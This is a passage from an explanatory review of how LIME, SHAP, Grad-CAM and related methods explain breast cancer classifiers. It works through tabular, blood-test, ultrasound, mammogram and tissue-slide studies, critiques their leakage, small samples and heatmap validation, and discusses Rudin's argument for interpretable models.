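Two of the published rules also contradict each other. One always classifies tumours of up to 2 cm as benign in patients up to about 31 years old. The other classifies tumours of the same size as malignant, with 99% precision, in patients up to about 41. The second rule covers every patient covered by the first, so one of the labels is probably a misprint.

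Liang (2025), in *Enhancing Breast Cancer Prediction with RGX Models*, applied LIME to four datasets and found that overall survival time was a key feature in one of them. Liang treats the flagged features as confirming the biology behind the predictions, but survival time cannot help a doctor diagnose a patient because it is not known at diagnosis. *Predicting 30-Day Readmission Risks in Breast Cancer Patients* explicitly aims to avoid leakage, the use of information that would not be available at the time of prediction.

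Questionnaire answers can cause a subtler version of the problem. *A Hybrid Algorithm of ML and XAI to Prevent Breast Cancer* used SHAP on records from 400 people in Indonesia, half of them with cancer. According to Arravalli and colleagues, its best classifier was 85% accurate, and the leading features included age at first pregnancy, length of breastfeeding and a high-fat diet. If patients described their diets after learning they had cancer, the diagnosis may have changed what they remembered or reported.

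### Blood tests from 116 women in Coimbra

Blood tests would be cheap and easy to repeat, so researchers have looked for signs of cancer in them. Patrício, Pereira and colleagues (2018), in *Using Resistin, glucose, age and BMI*, compared 64 women newly diagnosed with breast cancer in Coimbra, Portugal, with 52 healthy volunteers. They took the patients' blood before surgery or treatment, so treatment could not have affected the results. Median glucose was 105.6 mg/dL in patients and 88.2 mg/dL in volunteers, and median resistin was 17.3 ng/mL in patients and 11.6 ng/mL in volunteers.

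Their best classifier used glucose, resistin, age and body mass index (BMI). They report that it detected 82–88% of the cancers and correctly cleared 85–90% of the volunteers. These ranges probably describe the average over 500 random splits of the same 116 women. They are too narrow to show how the classifier would perform on a new group of women, because each test set contained only 16 volunteers and the only possible result between 85% and 90% is 14 out of 16.

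*Discovery of Interpretable Patterns of Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Karim, Mohamad and Nohuddin, 2025) applied SHAP to two tree-based classifiers trained on this dataset, after converting each measurement into low, medium or high. High glucose, medium resistin and middle age raised the score for cancer, while low glucose, low resistin and young age lowered it. Liang's LIME analysis also flagged glucose.

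Old age lowered the score in the random forest, although breast cancer becomes more common as women get older. Recruitment probably explains this. The volunteers, aged 24 to 89, included relatively more young and old women than the patients did, so the classifier could use middle age as a clue to who was a patient. This would also explain why age ranked third in Patrício and colleagues' random forest but had almost no diagnostic value by itself, since the AUC of a single feature detects a steady rise or fall in risk and can miss a peak in the middle.

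Recruitment also limits what the glucose result can mean. A doctor usually needs to know whether a lump is malignant or benign, but the Coimbra dataset includes no women with benign lumps. SHAP can therefore show only that glucose helped separate cancer patients from healthy volunteers.

Karim and colleagues supported their SHAP results with association rules, which are combinations of features that tend to occur with one class. Many of the rules they list have 100% confidence but cover only three women. The chance that three women picked at random from the dataset would all be patients is

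$$\frac{64}{116}\times\frac{63}{115}\times\frac{62}{114}\approx0.16$$

The search generated 723,938 rules, so it would have found many "perfect" ones by luck. The rule that links high BMI in young women to good health is based on four people. SHAP gave a similar result for high BMI, but it used data from the same 116 women.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Serum-Based Metabolomics in Breast Cancer Diagnostics* used SHAP to rank substances in the blood of 103 patients and 31 healthy people. The researchers balanced the groups with SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by blending similar real ones. Equal groups would have required 72 artificial healthy people. If the researchers added these before setting aside their test cases, some test cases would be blends of people in the training data, which is another form of leakage.

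Gene-expression studies, which measure how active each gene is in a sample, have even more features for each person. Kallah-Dagadu, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,208 observations and 3,602 genes in *Breast cancer prediction based on gene expression data*. They used Shapley values, partial dependence plots and ALE plots, and identified the ten most important genes with a separate method, Leaving-One-Covariate-In. A random forest and a support vector machine ranked the genes similarly. But the activity of different genes often rises and falls together, so their rankings may be as unstable as those of overlapping nuclear measurements. Researchers would need to find that the same genes rank highly in samples from other patients before treating them as biological markers.

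### Explanations in radiologists' own terms

Karimzadeh, Vakanski and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Explainability of BI-RADS Descriptors in a Multi-task Framework*, built an ultrasound classifier that describes a tumour before judging it. From the image, a neural network predicts five BI-RADS descriptors:

- **Shape:** oval, round or irregular.
- **Orientation:** parallel to the skin or not.
- **Margin:** a clear edge (circumscribed), or one that is blurred, angular, lobed or spiky (spiculated).
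- **Echo pattern:** how bright the mass looks, for example darker than fat (hypoechoic) or equally bright (isoechoic).
- **Posterior features:** whether the area behind the mass looks brighter or lies in shadow.

The next part of the network uses these predictions to classify the tumour as benign or malignant, and SHAP divides the result among the descriptors. The researchers trained and tested the system on 2,186 images. It was 91.3% accurate and detected 94% of the malignant tumours. LIME gave similar explanations in most cases, but the researchers chose SHAP because it was more consistent in difficult ones.

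If SHAP attributes a malignant result to a spiculated margin, a radiologist can check on the scan whether the margin is spiculated and then judge whether that is a good reason to suspect cancer. A heatmap over raw pixels is harder to check because it shows which regions influenced the network's prediction but not which features of those regions mattered.

For one malignant tumour, SHAP attributed the prediction to the spiculated and angular margin, the irregular shape and the orientation, all well-known warning signs. It also flagged the isoechoic pattern, which Karimzadeh and colleagues say is not a typical sign of cancer and needs further analysis. They list a hypoechoic pattern among the reasons for a benign result in one image, but it counted towards malignancy in two others. The network may weigh this pattern differently depending on the other descriptors, but either way a radiologist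 can see the inconsistency and question it.

The first step of the check is essential because the network often gets a descriptor wrong. Its accuracy ranged from 81% for echo pattern to 89% for margin. If the errors were independent, all five descriptors would be right in about 45% of images. The true share is probably higher, since some images are hard in every respect. SHAP explains the final result using the predicted descriptors, so it can give a large attribution to a spiculated margin that isn't there.

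The explanation also covers only the last stage of the network. Of the 1,459 malignant images, 994 came from a collection from which the researchers took no benign images. The network could have learned to recognise that collection, perhaps from the look of its scans, and this could have influenced the predicted descriptors. SHAP would then attribute the prediction to features of the tumour when it partly reflected where the image came from.

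Whether a radiologist can make sense of an explanation depends more on the features it names than on the tool that produced it. Moldovanu, Munteanu and colleagues (2025), in *Breast Lesion Detection Using Weakly Dependent Customized Features and Machine Learning Models*, also used SHAP and LIME, on 438 benign and 211 malignant ultrasound images. Three of their classifiers relied on a feature that counts the pixels with grey levels from 64 to 95. A computer can verify that count, but a radiologist has no medical reason to expect it to be high or low in cancer. Such measurements may still improve accuracy. Militello and Vitabile (2025), in *Breast Cancer Malignancy Prediction through Explainable Models*, added computer-measured image features to BI-RADS information. The combination reached an AUC of 0.956 and outperformed BI-RADS information alone.

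Similar descriptors come up in studies of the most uncertain cases. BI-RADS category 4 covers suspicious lesions with a 2% to 95% chance of being malignant, which doctors normally biopsy. In *Risk assessment of BI-RADS category 4 breast lesions based on imaging features*, an XGBoost classifier had an AUC of 0.881, and the key signs of malignancy across the models were spiculated margins, irregular shape and high density. Density here refers to the lesion, not to the whole breast as in the Saudi records.

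In *Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model and Radiologist Review Performances* (Oztekin, Katar and colleagues, 2024), an experienced radiologist recorded the descriptors for 791 lesions in 752 patients, all of whom had biopsies. XGBoost classified 94.3% of 159 test lesions correctly. In the data, most lesions with irregular shapes or margins were malignant. The scans came before the biopsies, which avoids the leakage in the Nigerian records. But if someone describing old scans for a dataset knows the biopsy results, that knowledge can influence the descriptions.

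UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mammographic Mass* (2007) would allow a simple test of SHAP and LIME on radiologists' descriptions, although published examples seem to be rare. It contains 961 masses from a German hospital, 445 of them malignant, with the patient's age and the shape, margin and density of each mass. Density is coded in reverse, from 1 for high to 4 for fat-containing, so red dots on a SHAP plot would mark the least dense masses. The dataset also includes the radiologists' overall BI-RADS grade, which is labelled "non-predictive". If a researcher used the grade as an input, SHAP would probably rank it first, but this would show only that the classifier relied on the radiologists' own assessment.

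## What do the tools show on mammograms, ultrasound scans and tissue slides?

On an image, LIME and SHAP mark the patches that most affect a network's score. On tissue slides, LIME has often marked large, misshapen nuclei, which pathologists also look for. The results on mammograms are weaker. Most quantitative tests on mammograms used Grad-CAM, and in one the hottest point of the heatmap missed the lesion in more than half of the cases. In many other papers, researchers show heatmaps without checking them against an expert's outline of the lesion.

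### How LIME and SHAP explain an image

LIME works on an image much as it does on a table of measurements. A single pixel has almost no effect on a neural network's score, so the features are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. A segmentation program first cuts the image into these patches. LIME then makes copies of the image, covers a random selection of patches in each copy, usually with grey or black, and fits its weighted linear formula to the network's scores for the copies.

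Suppose a network gives a mammogram a score of 0.90, and the image has only three superpixels: a mass, the tissue beside it and a far corner. Covering the mass lowers the score by 0.60, covering the tissue beside it lowers it by 0.10, and covering the corner changes nothing. If these invented effects simply add up, the formula is

$$g=0.20+0.60\,m+0.10\,t+0\,c$$

where $m$, $t$ and $c$ are 1 when the mass, the tissue and the corner are visible and 0 when they are covered. The coefficients become colours on a heatmap, with the strongest colour on the mass.

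SHAP can use the same covered copies, as *Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Medical Imaging* (Alnawali, Hadi and colleagues, 2026) describes. The superpixels become the players, and $v(S)$ is the network's score when only the superpixels in $S$ are visible. In this example SHAP also gives 0.60, 0.10 and 0. The base value is 0.20, the score of a completely covered image. SHAP therefore compares the patient's image with a blank image that has no medical meaning, whereas with a table of measurements it compares the patient with other patients. Some versions of SHAP use a network's gradients to give each pixel its own value, but those versions are not model-agnostic.

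Real images need more patches. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used LIME's default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. Fifty superpixels allow $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion, so 1,000 copies cover only a tiny fraction of them, and two runs can give different weights.

The covering colour also matters because no training image showed a breast with a flat grey patch, so the patch itself may cause part of the change in score. The 2019 paper addressed this by filling each gap with realistic content from a generative model, a program that produces new images.

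Mammograms also lose detail when they are shrunk to fit a standard network. Mellado, Mayeta-Revilla and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning*, worked with mammograms that averaged 2,647 by 3,387 pixels, whereas standard networks take images of 224 by 224. Shrinking a mammogram to that size leaves fewer than 1% of the pixels, and tiny specks of calcium can disappear before any explanation method is applied. If LIME then divides the smaller image into 50 equal patches, each patch covers about 180,000 pixels of the original.

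### Why the result is a place and not a property

Covering a superpixel removes its edge, brightness and texture at once, along with anything lying on top of it. The mass in the example would get a weight of 0.60 whether the network had responded to a spiculated margin, high density or a metal clip. The radiologist has to guess which, and one who sees a spiculated mass under the hottest patch will naturally assume it was the spikes. The BI-RADS descriptors in Karimzadeh and colleagues' ultrasound system avoid this ambiguity.

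Partial dependence plots are not useful when applied directly to pixels, because they only make sense for a feature that means the same thing in every patient. The same pixel may lie inside a mass in one mammogram and in the empty background of another, so a curve of the average score against that pixel's brightness would be uninformative. If software first measures a meaningful feature, such as the area of each nucleus, and the classifier uses those measurements, the plots work as before.

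For networks that read the image directly, researchers can use several other methods, including Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV starts with example images that do and do not contain a concept, such as dead tissue. It finds the direction inside the network that separates the two groups, then checks whether moving an image's internal representation in that direction raises the score. A related method uses a measured quantity instead of a yes-or-no concept. This makes it closer to a partial dependence plot, although it gives a slope at one point rather than a curve. The computer scientist Mara Graziani used such concept vectors to explain breast tissue classifiers in terms of the shape and appearance of nuclei, according to Computer Vision News (2022).

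Another substitute, Rad4XCNN, looks for correlations between a network's internal features and standard measurements of the image. Mellado and colleagues report that when its developers tested it on breast ultrasound scans, the features of two kinds of network correlated well with the measurements, but those of a third kind, the vision transformer, showed no meaningful correlation.

Counterfactual images give a more direct explanation by showing the smallest change that would flip the diagnosis. A series of edits that made one margin steadily spikier would give something like an ICE curve for that patient. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that it is difficult to produce altered tissue that is still biologically possible. They also warn that a network's version of a concept can drift from the clinical definition.

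### Tumour cells in lymph nodes

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases* (Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and da Silva, 2019) describes one of the first uses of LIME on medical images. It applied LIME to two publicly available networks, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97, that detect breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. Each image was a patch of tissue 96 pixels wide, roughly a tenth of a millimetre. The training label indicated only whether the central square, a ninth of the patch's area, contained at least one pixel of tumour.

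The researchers used 10,000 covered copies per image, ten times LIME's default. The weights then varied across repeated runs by only 0.0001 to 0.001 on average, while the largest weights were typically between 0.5 and 0.9. With enough copies, LIME can be very repeatable as long as the superpixels stay the same.

The strongest weights often fell on large, pale nuclei with irregular shapes. Small, dark, round nuclei rarely got much weight, though they were common in the patches. This fits the standard grading of breast cancers, in which marked variation in the size and shape of nuclei gets the highest score. The match is more interesting than in WDBC because nobody had programmed these networks to measure nuclei.

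The comparison with medical annotations is less convincing. Pathologists and students at two Dutch hospitals had outlined the metastases, and the highlighted areas generally lay inside those outlines. But Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues judged this by eye on about forty images and calculated no overlap score. They print ten correctly detected tumours for each network. In six of the ten, the metastasis covered all or nearly all of the patch, so any highlighted area would almost certainly lie inside it. No pathologist reviewed the explanations, and the researchers call for such a review.

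### How the choice of superpixels changes the picture

The same study compared three standard segmentation programs and a simple grid, using the same networks and images.

| Way of cutting the image | What happened |
|---|---|
| Felzenszwalb | Sometimes merged a whole area of tumour into one patch, often with a weight above 0.95 |
| SLIC | Tended to give the lowest weights |
| Quickshift | Roughly agreed with the other two on the important areas, but offered little control over the number of patches |
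| Square grids, from 9 to 576 squares, added together | Less detail, but often a similar overall pattern |

The biggest differences arose in patches filled with uniform tumour. In one patch, the network gave cancer a probability of over 98%, yet LIME gave low weights everywhere. A simplified case, in which a network returns 1 if any tumour is visible and 0 otherwise, shows why. If the software cuts a patch of uniform tumour into $m$ pieces, covering one piece changes the output only when all the others are already covered. If LIME covers each piece half the time and counts all the altered copies of the patch equally, each piece gets a weight of $1/2^{m-1}$. SHAP divides the full score equally among the pieces, so each gets $1/m$.

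| Pieces of tumour | LIME weight of each piece | SHAP value of each piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 30 | about 0.000000002 | 0.03 |

Every row uses the same network and tissue. A nearly white LIME map can therefore come from a patch full of tumour as well as from a healthy one. The LIME maps were nearly white for patches that the networks classified as healthy. SHAP values, by contrast, add up to the score, so their total would distinguish the two.

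In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tested how segmentation changes LIME's explanations, using images of blood cells infected with malaria. They compared LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as relevant, using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the shared area divided by the combined area. Over 85 correctly detected infections, the average coefficient was 0.52 with LIME's default segmentation program and 0.98 with another program, Compact-Watershed. Tuning the default program's settings raised its average to 0.89. The classifier was the same throughout, so a poor match may come from the segmentation alone.

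The high scores should be treated with some caution because the researchers had tuned the settings to maximise this overlap. The Compact-Watershed scores also varied very little between images (a standard deviation of 0.006), which would be surprising for small hand-marked areas. The calculation may also have counted agreement about the empty background.

Tuning creates a similar problem for tissue slides. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues judged settings by how interpretable the resulting explanations were. If a researcher adjusts the superpixels until the picture makes sense, the fact that it makes sense is weak evidence about the network. A follow-up by the same team, *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020), used a search program to tune the settings towards three goals: a linear formula that fits the network's scores well, a high weight for the top superpixel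 and a small area for that superpixel. The results agreed well between runs and matched the medical outlines. However, only the first goal concerns how accurately the explanation describes the network, while the other two favour a small, bright spot whether or not the network used one.

### Nuclei as superpixels

Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology*, replaced LIME's arbitrary patches with the outlines of nuclei. Their method, Sharp-LIME, uses existing outlines or draws them with a second network, and divides the background into nine squares. A pathologist can then find and judge each feature. The explanation still doesn't show whether a nucleus influenced the prediction because of its size, shape or colour, and it has no patch for larger structures such as glands.

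The team tested Sharp-LIME on breast tissue in which every nucleus was labelled by type. Tumour nuclei had an average weight of 0.022, compared with −0.018 for the background squares, and their weights were significantly higher than those of inflammatory and connective-tissue nuclei. Tumour nuclei were also the most common type, which might have produced this result by itself. To check, the researchers applied Sharp-LIME to an untrained network with random settings. The weights fell almost to zero, so the pattern came from what the trained network had learned. However, the average weight for tumour nuclei was smaller than its spread of 0.03, so many individual tumour nuclei probably had weights near or below zero.

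Sharp-LIME was also more repeatable than ordinary LIME. Over three runs with different random seeds, the rank correlation of the superpixels was 0.18 for Sharp-LIME and 0.015 for LIME. A measure of agreement on the top superpixel's weight was 0.62 for Sharp-LIME and 0.38 for LIME. A rank correlation of 0.18 is still close to no agreement, so only the most prominent nuclei deserve attention. The researchers used only 200 covered copies of each image, and more would probably have improved repeatability.

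Five digital pathology specialists looked at a few of the images. Three found Sharp-LIME easier to understand than LIME and Grad-CAM, and two said it increased their confidence in the network. Graziani and colleagues acknowledge that five people are too few for firm conclusions.

Newer work on tissue slides often uses more networks and more explanation methods. Alnawali and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and another method to networks trained on BreakHis, a public collection of 7,909 images from 82 patients. They report that the methods emphasised glands and areas rich in nuclei, in line with clinical practice. Benign breast tissue also has glands and nuclei, so this doesn't show that the networks had learned to recognise cancer. The best network was 99.4% accurate in testing, but only 89.2% accurate on the validation images. The researchers kept each patient's images together and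 reserved 10% for testing, so the test set would include only about eight patients.

### How to measure a heatmap

A heatmap may miss the lesion or misrepresent what the network used. Researchers have separate measures for these two failures.

| Measure | What researchers do | Sign of a good map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | Check whether the hottest point lies inside the lesion | It does in most images |
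| Dice coefficient | Compare the hot area with the outlined lesion | The two areas largely coincide |
| Deletion curve | Cover the hottest regions first and record the score | The score falls quickly |
| Insertion curve | Start from a blurred or blank image and restore the hottest regions first | The score rises quickly |
| ROAR (remove and retrain) | Remove the hottest regions from all images and train a new network | Accuracy drops more than after random removal |
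| Randomisation test | Replace the network's learned settings with random ones | The map changes |

The Pointing Game and the Dice coefficient test whether the map agrees with a radiologist's or pathologist's outline, while the other measures test whether it shows what the network relies on. If a network relied on a metal marker that technicians place beside suspicious lumps, an accurate map would highlight the marker. That map would do well on the deletion curve but score zero in the Pointing Game. A map that highlighted the lump would score higher in the Pointing Game but misrepresent what the network used.

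The measures of the network have a different weakness, because partly covered images look unnatural. ROAR avoids this by training a new network on images with the same gaps, but the result describes the new network and only indirectly the original one.

Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 pathology studies for their August 2026 review, and they believe the field's main challenge is to move from displaying heatmaps to testing them. They recommend LIME for locating evidence when a hospital cannot access a network's internals, as with a commercial product. They think SHAP suits classifiers whose inputs already have biological meaning, such as cell densities or gland counts, much better than networks that read raw patches of tissue.

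One survey recommends that researchers alter a region and measure the change in score before claiming that the region caused a prediction. The alteration should look like real tissue, for example a blur or a filling copied from nearby, rather than a black square. The survey also recommends reporting at least one method based on gradients and one based on altered images, and any disagreement between them. Few of the studies it covered had tested all three of the effect on the network, the clinical meaning of the highlighted features, and the stability of the maps between hospitals.

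### Heatmaps that miss the lesion on mammograms

The best-known measurements on mammograms come from Grad-CAM and related methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cerekci and colleagues (2024) compared these methods' heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around lesions. The hottest point fell inside the box in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM, 35% for Eigen-CAM and 30% for Grad-CAM++. A random point would fall inside a small box much less often, so the maps contained some information about the lesion's position. But a radiologist who relied on the hottest point would have looked in the wrong place most of the time.

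The network's mistakes do not explain the misses. When Cerekci and colleagues kept only the cancers that the network had detected, the figures barely changed (41%, 36% and 31%).

Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, tested four published systems on Finnish screening mammograms. They included 191 women with cancer and 191 healthy women of the same age whose mammograms came from the same type of machine. Two radiologists outlined the lesions, giving 370 outlines. The researchers drew a Grad-CAM map for each image and counted everything above a certain heat as the area of interest. They then calculated the Dice coefficient

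$$D=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where $A$ is the area of interest and $B$ the lesion. For every image they chose the cut-off that made the overlap as large as possible. A hospital could not do this, because it would need to know where the lesion was, so the results flatter the maps.

| System | AUC reported by its developers | AUC on the Finnish images | Median overlap with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
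| End2End | 0.95 | 0.69 | 4.2% |
| DMV-CNN | 0.89 | 0.57 | 38.0% |
| GMIC | 0.93 | 0.57 | 29.1% |
| GLAM | 0.88 | 0.53 | 10.8% |

The best detector, End2End, had the lowest overlap, with a Dice coefficient of 4.2%. Its maps could still have covered the lesions, because a hot area that contains the whole lesion but is $k$ times as large scores $2/(1+k)$. An area 47 times the size of the lesion would score about 4.2%, as would a map that marked the whole image if the lesion took up about 2% of it. This fits the researchers' description of End2End's maps as hot over large parts of the breast, whatever the size and position of the lesion.

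Overlap varied widely around the other medians. For GLAM, the median was only 11%, but the interquartile range was 52 percentage points, so the overlap must have been at least 52% in a quarter of the images. A radiologist looking at one map would not know whether its overlap was high or low.

### Unfaithful maps, or evidence outside the lesion?

Pertuz and colleagues conclude that successful systems use information from large areas of the breast and do not depend mainly on the lesion. This is possible because the density and texture of the whole breast help predict future cancer, and a tumour may cause faint changes around it that a radiologist would not outline. Pesapane and colleagues add that some signs, such as a distortion of the normal tissue pattern, have no clear edge, so a box around the lesion can leave out legitimate evidence.

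Klanecek and colleagues (2024) studied heatmaps from a network that predicts a woman's risk of cancer years ahead. When the cancer was up to about a year away, the maps concentrated on small areas, as they would for a visible lesion. When it was more than three years away, they reflected general features of the breast. This supports the idea that a network can use evidence outside a lesion, but only if the heatmaps correctly show where that evidence was.

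Alternatively, End2End may have used the lesions and Grad-CAM failed to show it. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid. In a common design for 224-pixel images, that grid has only 7 by 7 cells. The software then stretches the grid back to full size, so a small lesion can appear under a large highlighted area.

The Finnish results do not show which of these explanations is right. Four systems are too few to establish a link between accuracy and overlap, and three of them barely did better than guessing. Even End2End, with an AUC of 0.69, was a weak detector on these images. Other results suggest that the network matters as much as the map. Camurdan and colleagues (2025) used Grad-CAM on a network first trained on small patches of mammograms, and Pesapane and colleagues report an overlap ratio of 60% to 64% for it. That ratio is a different measure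 from the Dice coefficient, so the gap between the two studies may be smaller than it looks.

A more direct test would replace the lesion with realistic healthy tissue and run the network again. If the score fell sharply, the network had relied on the lesion, and a map that highlighted other areas was wrong. If the score barely changed, the network had relied on something outside the lesion, and researchers would still have to find out whether that was a real sign of disease or a coincidental pattern in the data. Pertuz and colleagues ruled out some possible coincidences by matching the machines and excluding women with earlier breast surgery, but they measured only overlap.

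### LIME and SHAP on mammograms and ultrasound scans

Quantitative tests of LIME and SHAP on breast scans are harder to find. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan applied both to a network that classified mammograms as benign or malignant. They also applied RISE, which covers random parts of an image and averages the effects. According to Mellado and colleagues, the areas highlighted by all three methods poorly matched those that radiologists considered important. RISE did slightly better, but none of the methods picked out the precise region. Poor localisation is therefore not limited to Grad-CAM, although here too it is unclear whether the maps or the network were at fault.

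Mellado and colleagues got better results with their own method, CorRELAX, which slides a small window across the full-size mammogram, covers random parts of each window and records how the network responds. The highest-scoring point fell on the lesion in 64% of cases on a map of the network's predictions and in 56% on a map built from correlations. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Cerekci and colleagues, who used different images and a different network. The CorRELAX network had also trained on close-up crops of annotated lesions, which gave it a much better chance of responding to the right places.

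Other recent papers show maps without comparing them to lesions. Badawi, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Breast Cancer Detection Using Hierarchical Multi-Scale and Edge-Aware Transformer Networks*, report over 99% accuracy on four mammogram collections and present maps from Grad-CAM, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. They checked that the maps were consistent with one another but say they did not validate them against experts' outlines. Consistent maps can still all highlight the wrong area, for instance if the network has learned to recognise a label in the corner of the film.

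The review by Pesapane and colleagues found 14 journal articles on explanations for mammography up to January 2026. Five offered only pictures that looked plausible, seven measured the explanations only on their own data, and two also tested them on data from elsewhere. None tested whether explanations helped radiologists read mammograms. One article drew SHAP maps over the pixels of mammograms, and its researchers judged the maps by eye.

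The review is probably incomplete. It left out conference papers, and its 14 studies don't include the one by Pertuz and colleagues, which deals with the same subject. The review's figures describe a small sample of the field, and it may have missed studies with readers.

Ultrasound poses additional difficulties because the images contain speckle, a grainy noise, and their appearance depends on how the operator holds the probe. Hameed and Sim (2026), in *Explainable AI in breast cancer ultrasound imaging*, warn that a slight change in the input can produce a very different explanation. Noise can also affect where a segmentation program draws its superpixels, which would change a LIME or SHAP map even if the network's score stayed the same. Hameed and Sim found no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation and little testing in clinics. Their table of leading systems lists accuracy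 and AUC for each system but no score for the explanations.

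## Would a simple model make the explanation unnecessary?

For measurements of cell nuclei, a simple model can replace both the complicated classifier and the tool that explains it, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the 1990s, a formula with three features did about as well as the neural networks and tree ensembles that researchers now explain with SHAP. The weights in such a formula still need careful interpretation, because they depend on which correlated features it includes. No model this simple is available for mammograms, and networks designed to show their reasoning reveal only part of it.

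### Three features and a flat boundary

Street, Wolberg and Mangasarian (1993), in *Nuclear feature extraction for breast tumor diagnosis*, tested combinations of the 30 WDBC features to find those that best separated benign from malignant samples. The winning classifier used worst area, worst smoothness and mean texture. It calls a sample malignant if

$$w_1\,(\text{worst area})+w_2\,(\text{worst smoothness})+w_3\,(\text{mean texture})>c$$

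where the weights $w$ and the cut-off $c$ are fixed numbers. The three features place each sample at a point in three-dimensional space, and the rule is a flat plane through that space.

The 1993 paper reports an accuracy of 97% from ten-fold cross-validation, in which the researchers train on nine tenths of the data, test on the rest and rotate through all ten parts. The dataset's documentation, by Wolberg and colleagues, gives 97.5% from repeated rounds of cross-validation. Either figure could be too high, because the search covered all 31,930 sets of one to four features, and some of them would have looked good on these 569 samples by luck.

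*Computerized Diagnosis of Breast Fine-Needle Aspirates* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1997) reports a fairer test, on new patients. The classifier was right on 188 of 192 samples, or 97.9%. It missed one of 63 malignant samples and called three of 129 benign ones malignant. According to the documentation from November 1995, it had made 176 correct diagnoses in a row. If both counts are right, all four errors fell among the other 16 patients, so the earlier count may have left out some doubtful cases.

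A plane using all 30 features separates the 569 original samples without error. The Wisconsin group still preferred a classifier with three features, because simpler classifiers often do better on new data. They also recommended using the system only as an aid. Only one investigator at one hospital had tested it, and a person looking at the slides correctly diagnosed all four samples the computer got wrong, helped by signs such as cell clumping that measurements of single nuclei leave out.

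Newer algorithms have added little on this dataset. Of the eight classifiers Bamodu and colleagues tested, logistic regression classified the most test samples correctly (112 of 114), and its AUC was 0.995, against 0.996 for the best. Its probabilities were also more reliable than the random forest's, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) of 0.022 against 0.032. *Comparative Explainable AI for Breast Cancer Classification* found no significant difference between logistic regression, XGBoost and a support vector machine. Neither study is large enough to rule out a small difference. Not every readable model performs as well, since a single decision tree had the lowest AUC of Bamodu and colleagues' eight classifiers, 0.916.

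### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks such results are normal. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read directly, and calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. When the data are a table of meaningful features, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same case but concedes that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy.

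Rudin also argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it reproduced the black box perfectly, it would be a readable model that could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even where the two agree, the explanation may rely on different features. Journalists fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, and concluded that it depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

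The objection about imperfect copies applies most directly to LIME, which fits a substitute model. SHAP does not try to copy the classifier. TreeExplainer can calculate SHAP values exactly, but they leave out a lot. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions", which describes SHAP well.

Rudin argues that a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, known as the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. WDBC is consistent with this argument, since boosted trees, logistic regression and a three-feature plane all do well on it. In other fields, the argument makes a simple, accurate model likely but doesn't prove that one exists, and finding it can take a lot of computing and expert time.

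Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require developers to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Even this rule would have changed the WDBC literature, because a paper that explained a neural network with SHAP would have had to compare the network's accuracy with that of logistic regression.

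### What defenders of black boxes reply

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *Stop comparing spells* illustrates this with two invented models that predict cardiac arrest. One uses five well-understood measurements and detects 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully interpret and detects 85%. In 1,000 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, the second model would give 100 more warnings.

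That would be a strong reason to use the black box, unless it also raised many more false alarms. *Stop comparing spells* argues that such gaps often exist because researchers put too little work into the interpretable model. Rudin accepts that some tasks might require a black box but reports never having encountered one. The answer therefore depends on the task, and for WDBC the evidence favours Rudin.

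Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that an explanation may not match what the model computes. They point out that experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement either, yet people rely on those explanations. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. They judge an explanation by whether it helps a doctor use the system, for example by predicting how its output would change with different inputs. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people do this.

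This defence depends on how reliable the explanation method is. In the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues described earlier, SHAP was close to guessing at predicting how a neural network would respond to a small change in a feature. With a linear model, a doctor can read this response from the weights.

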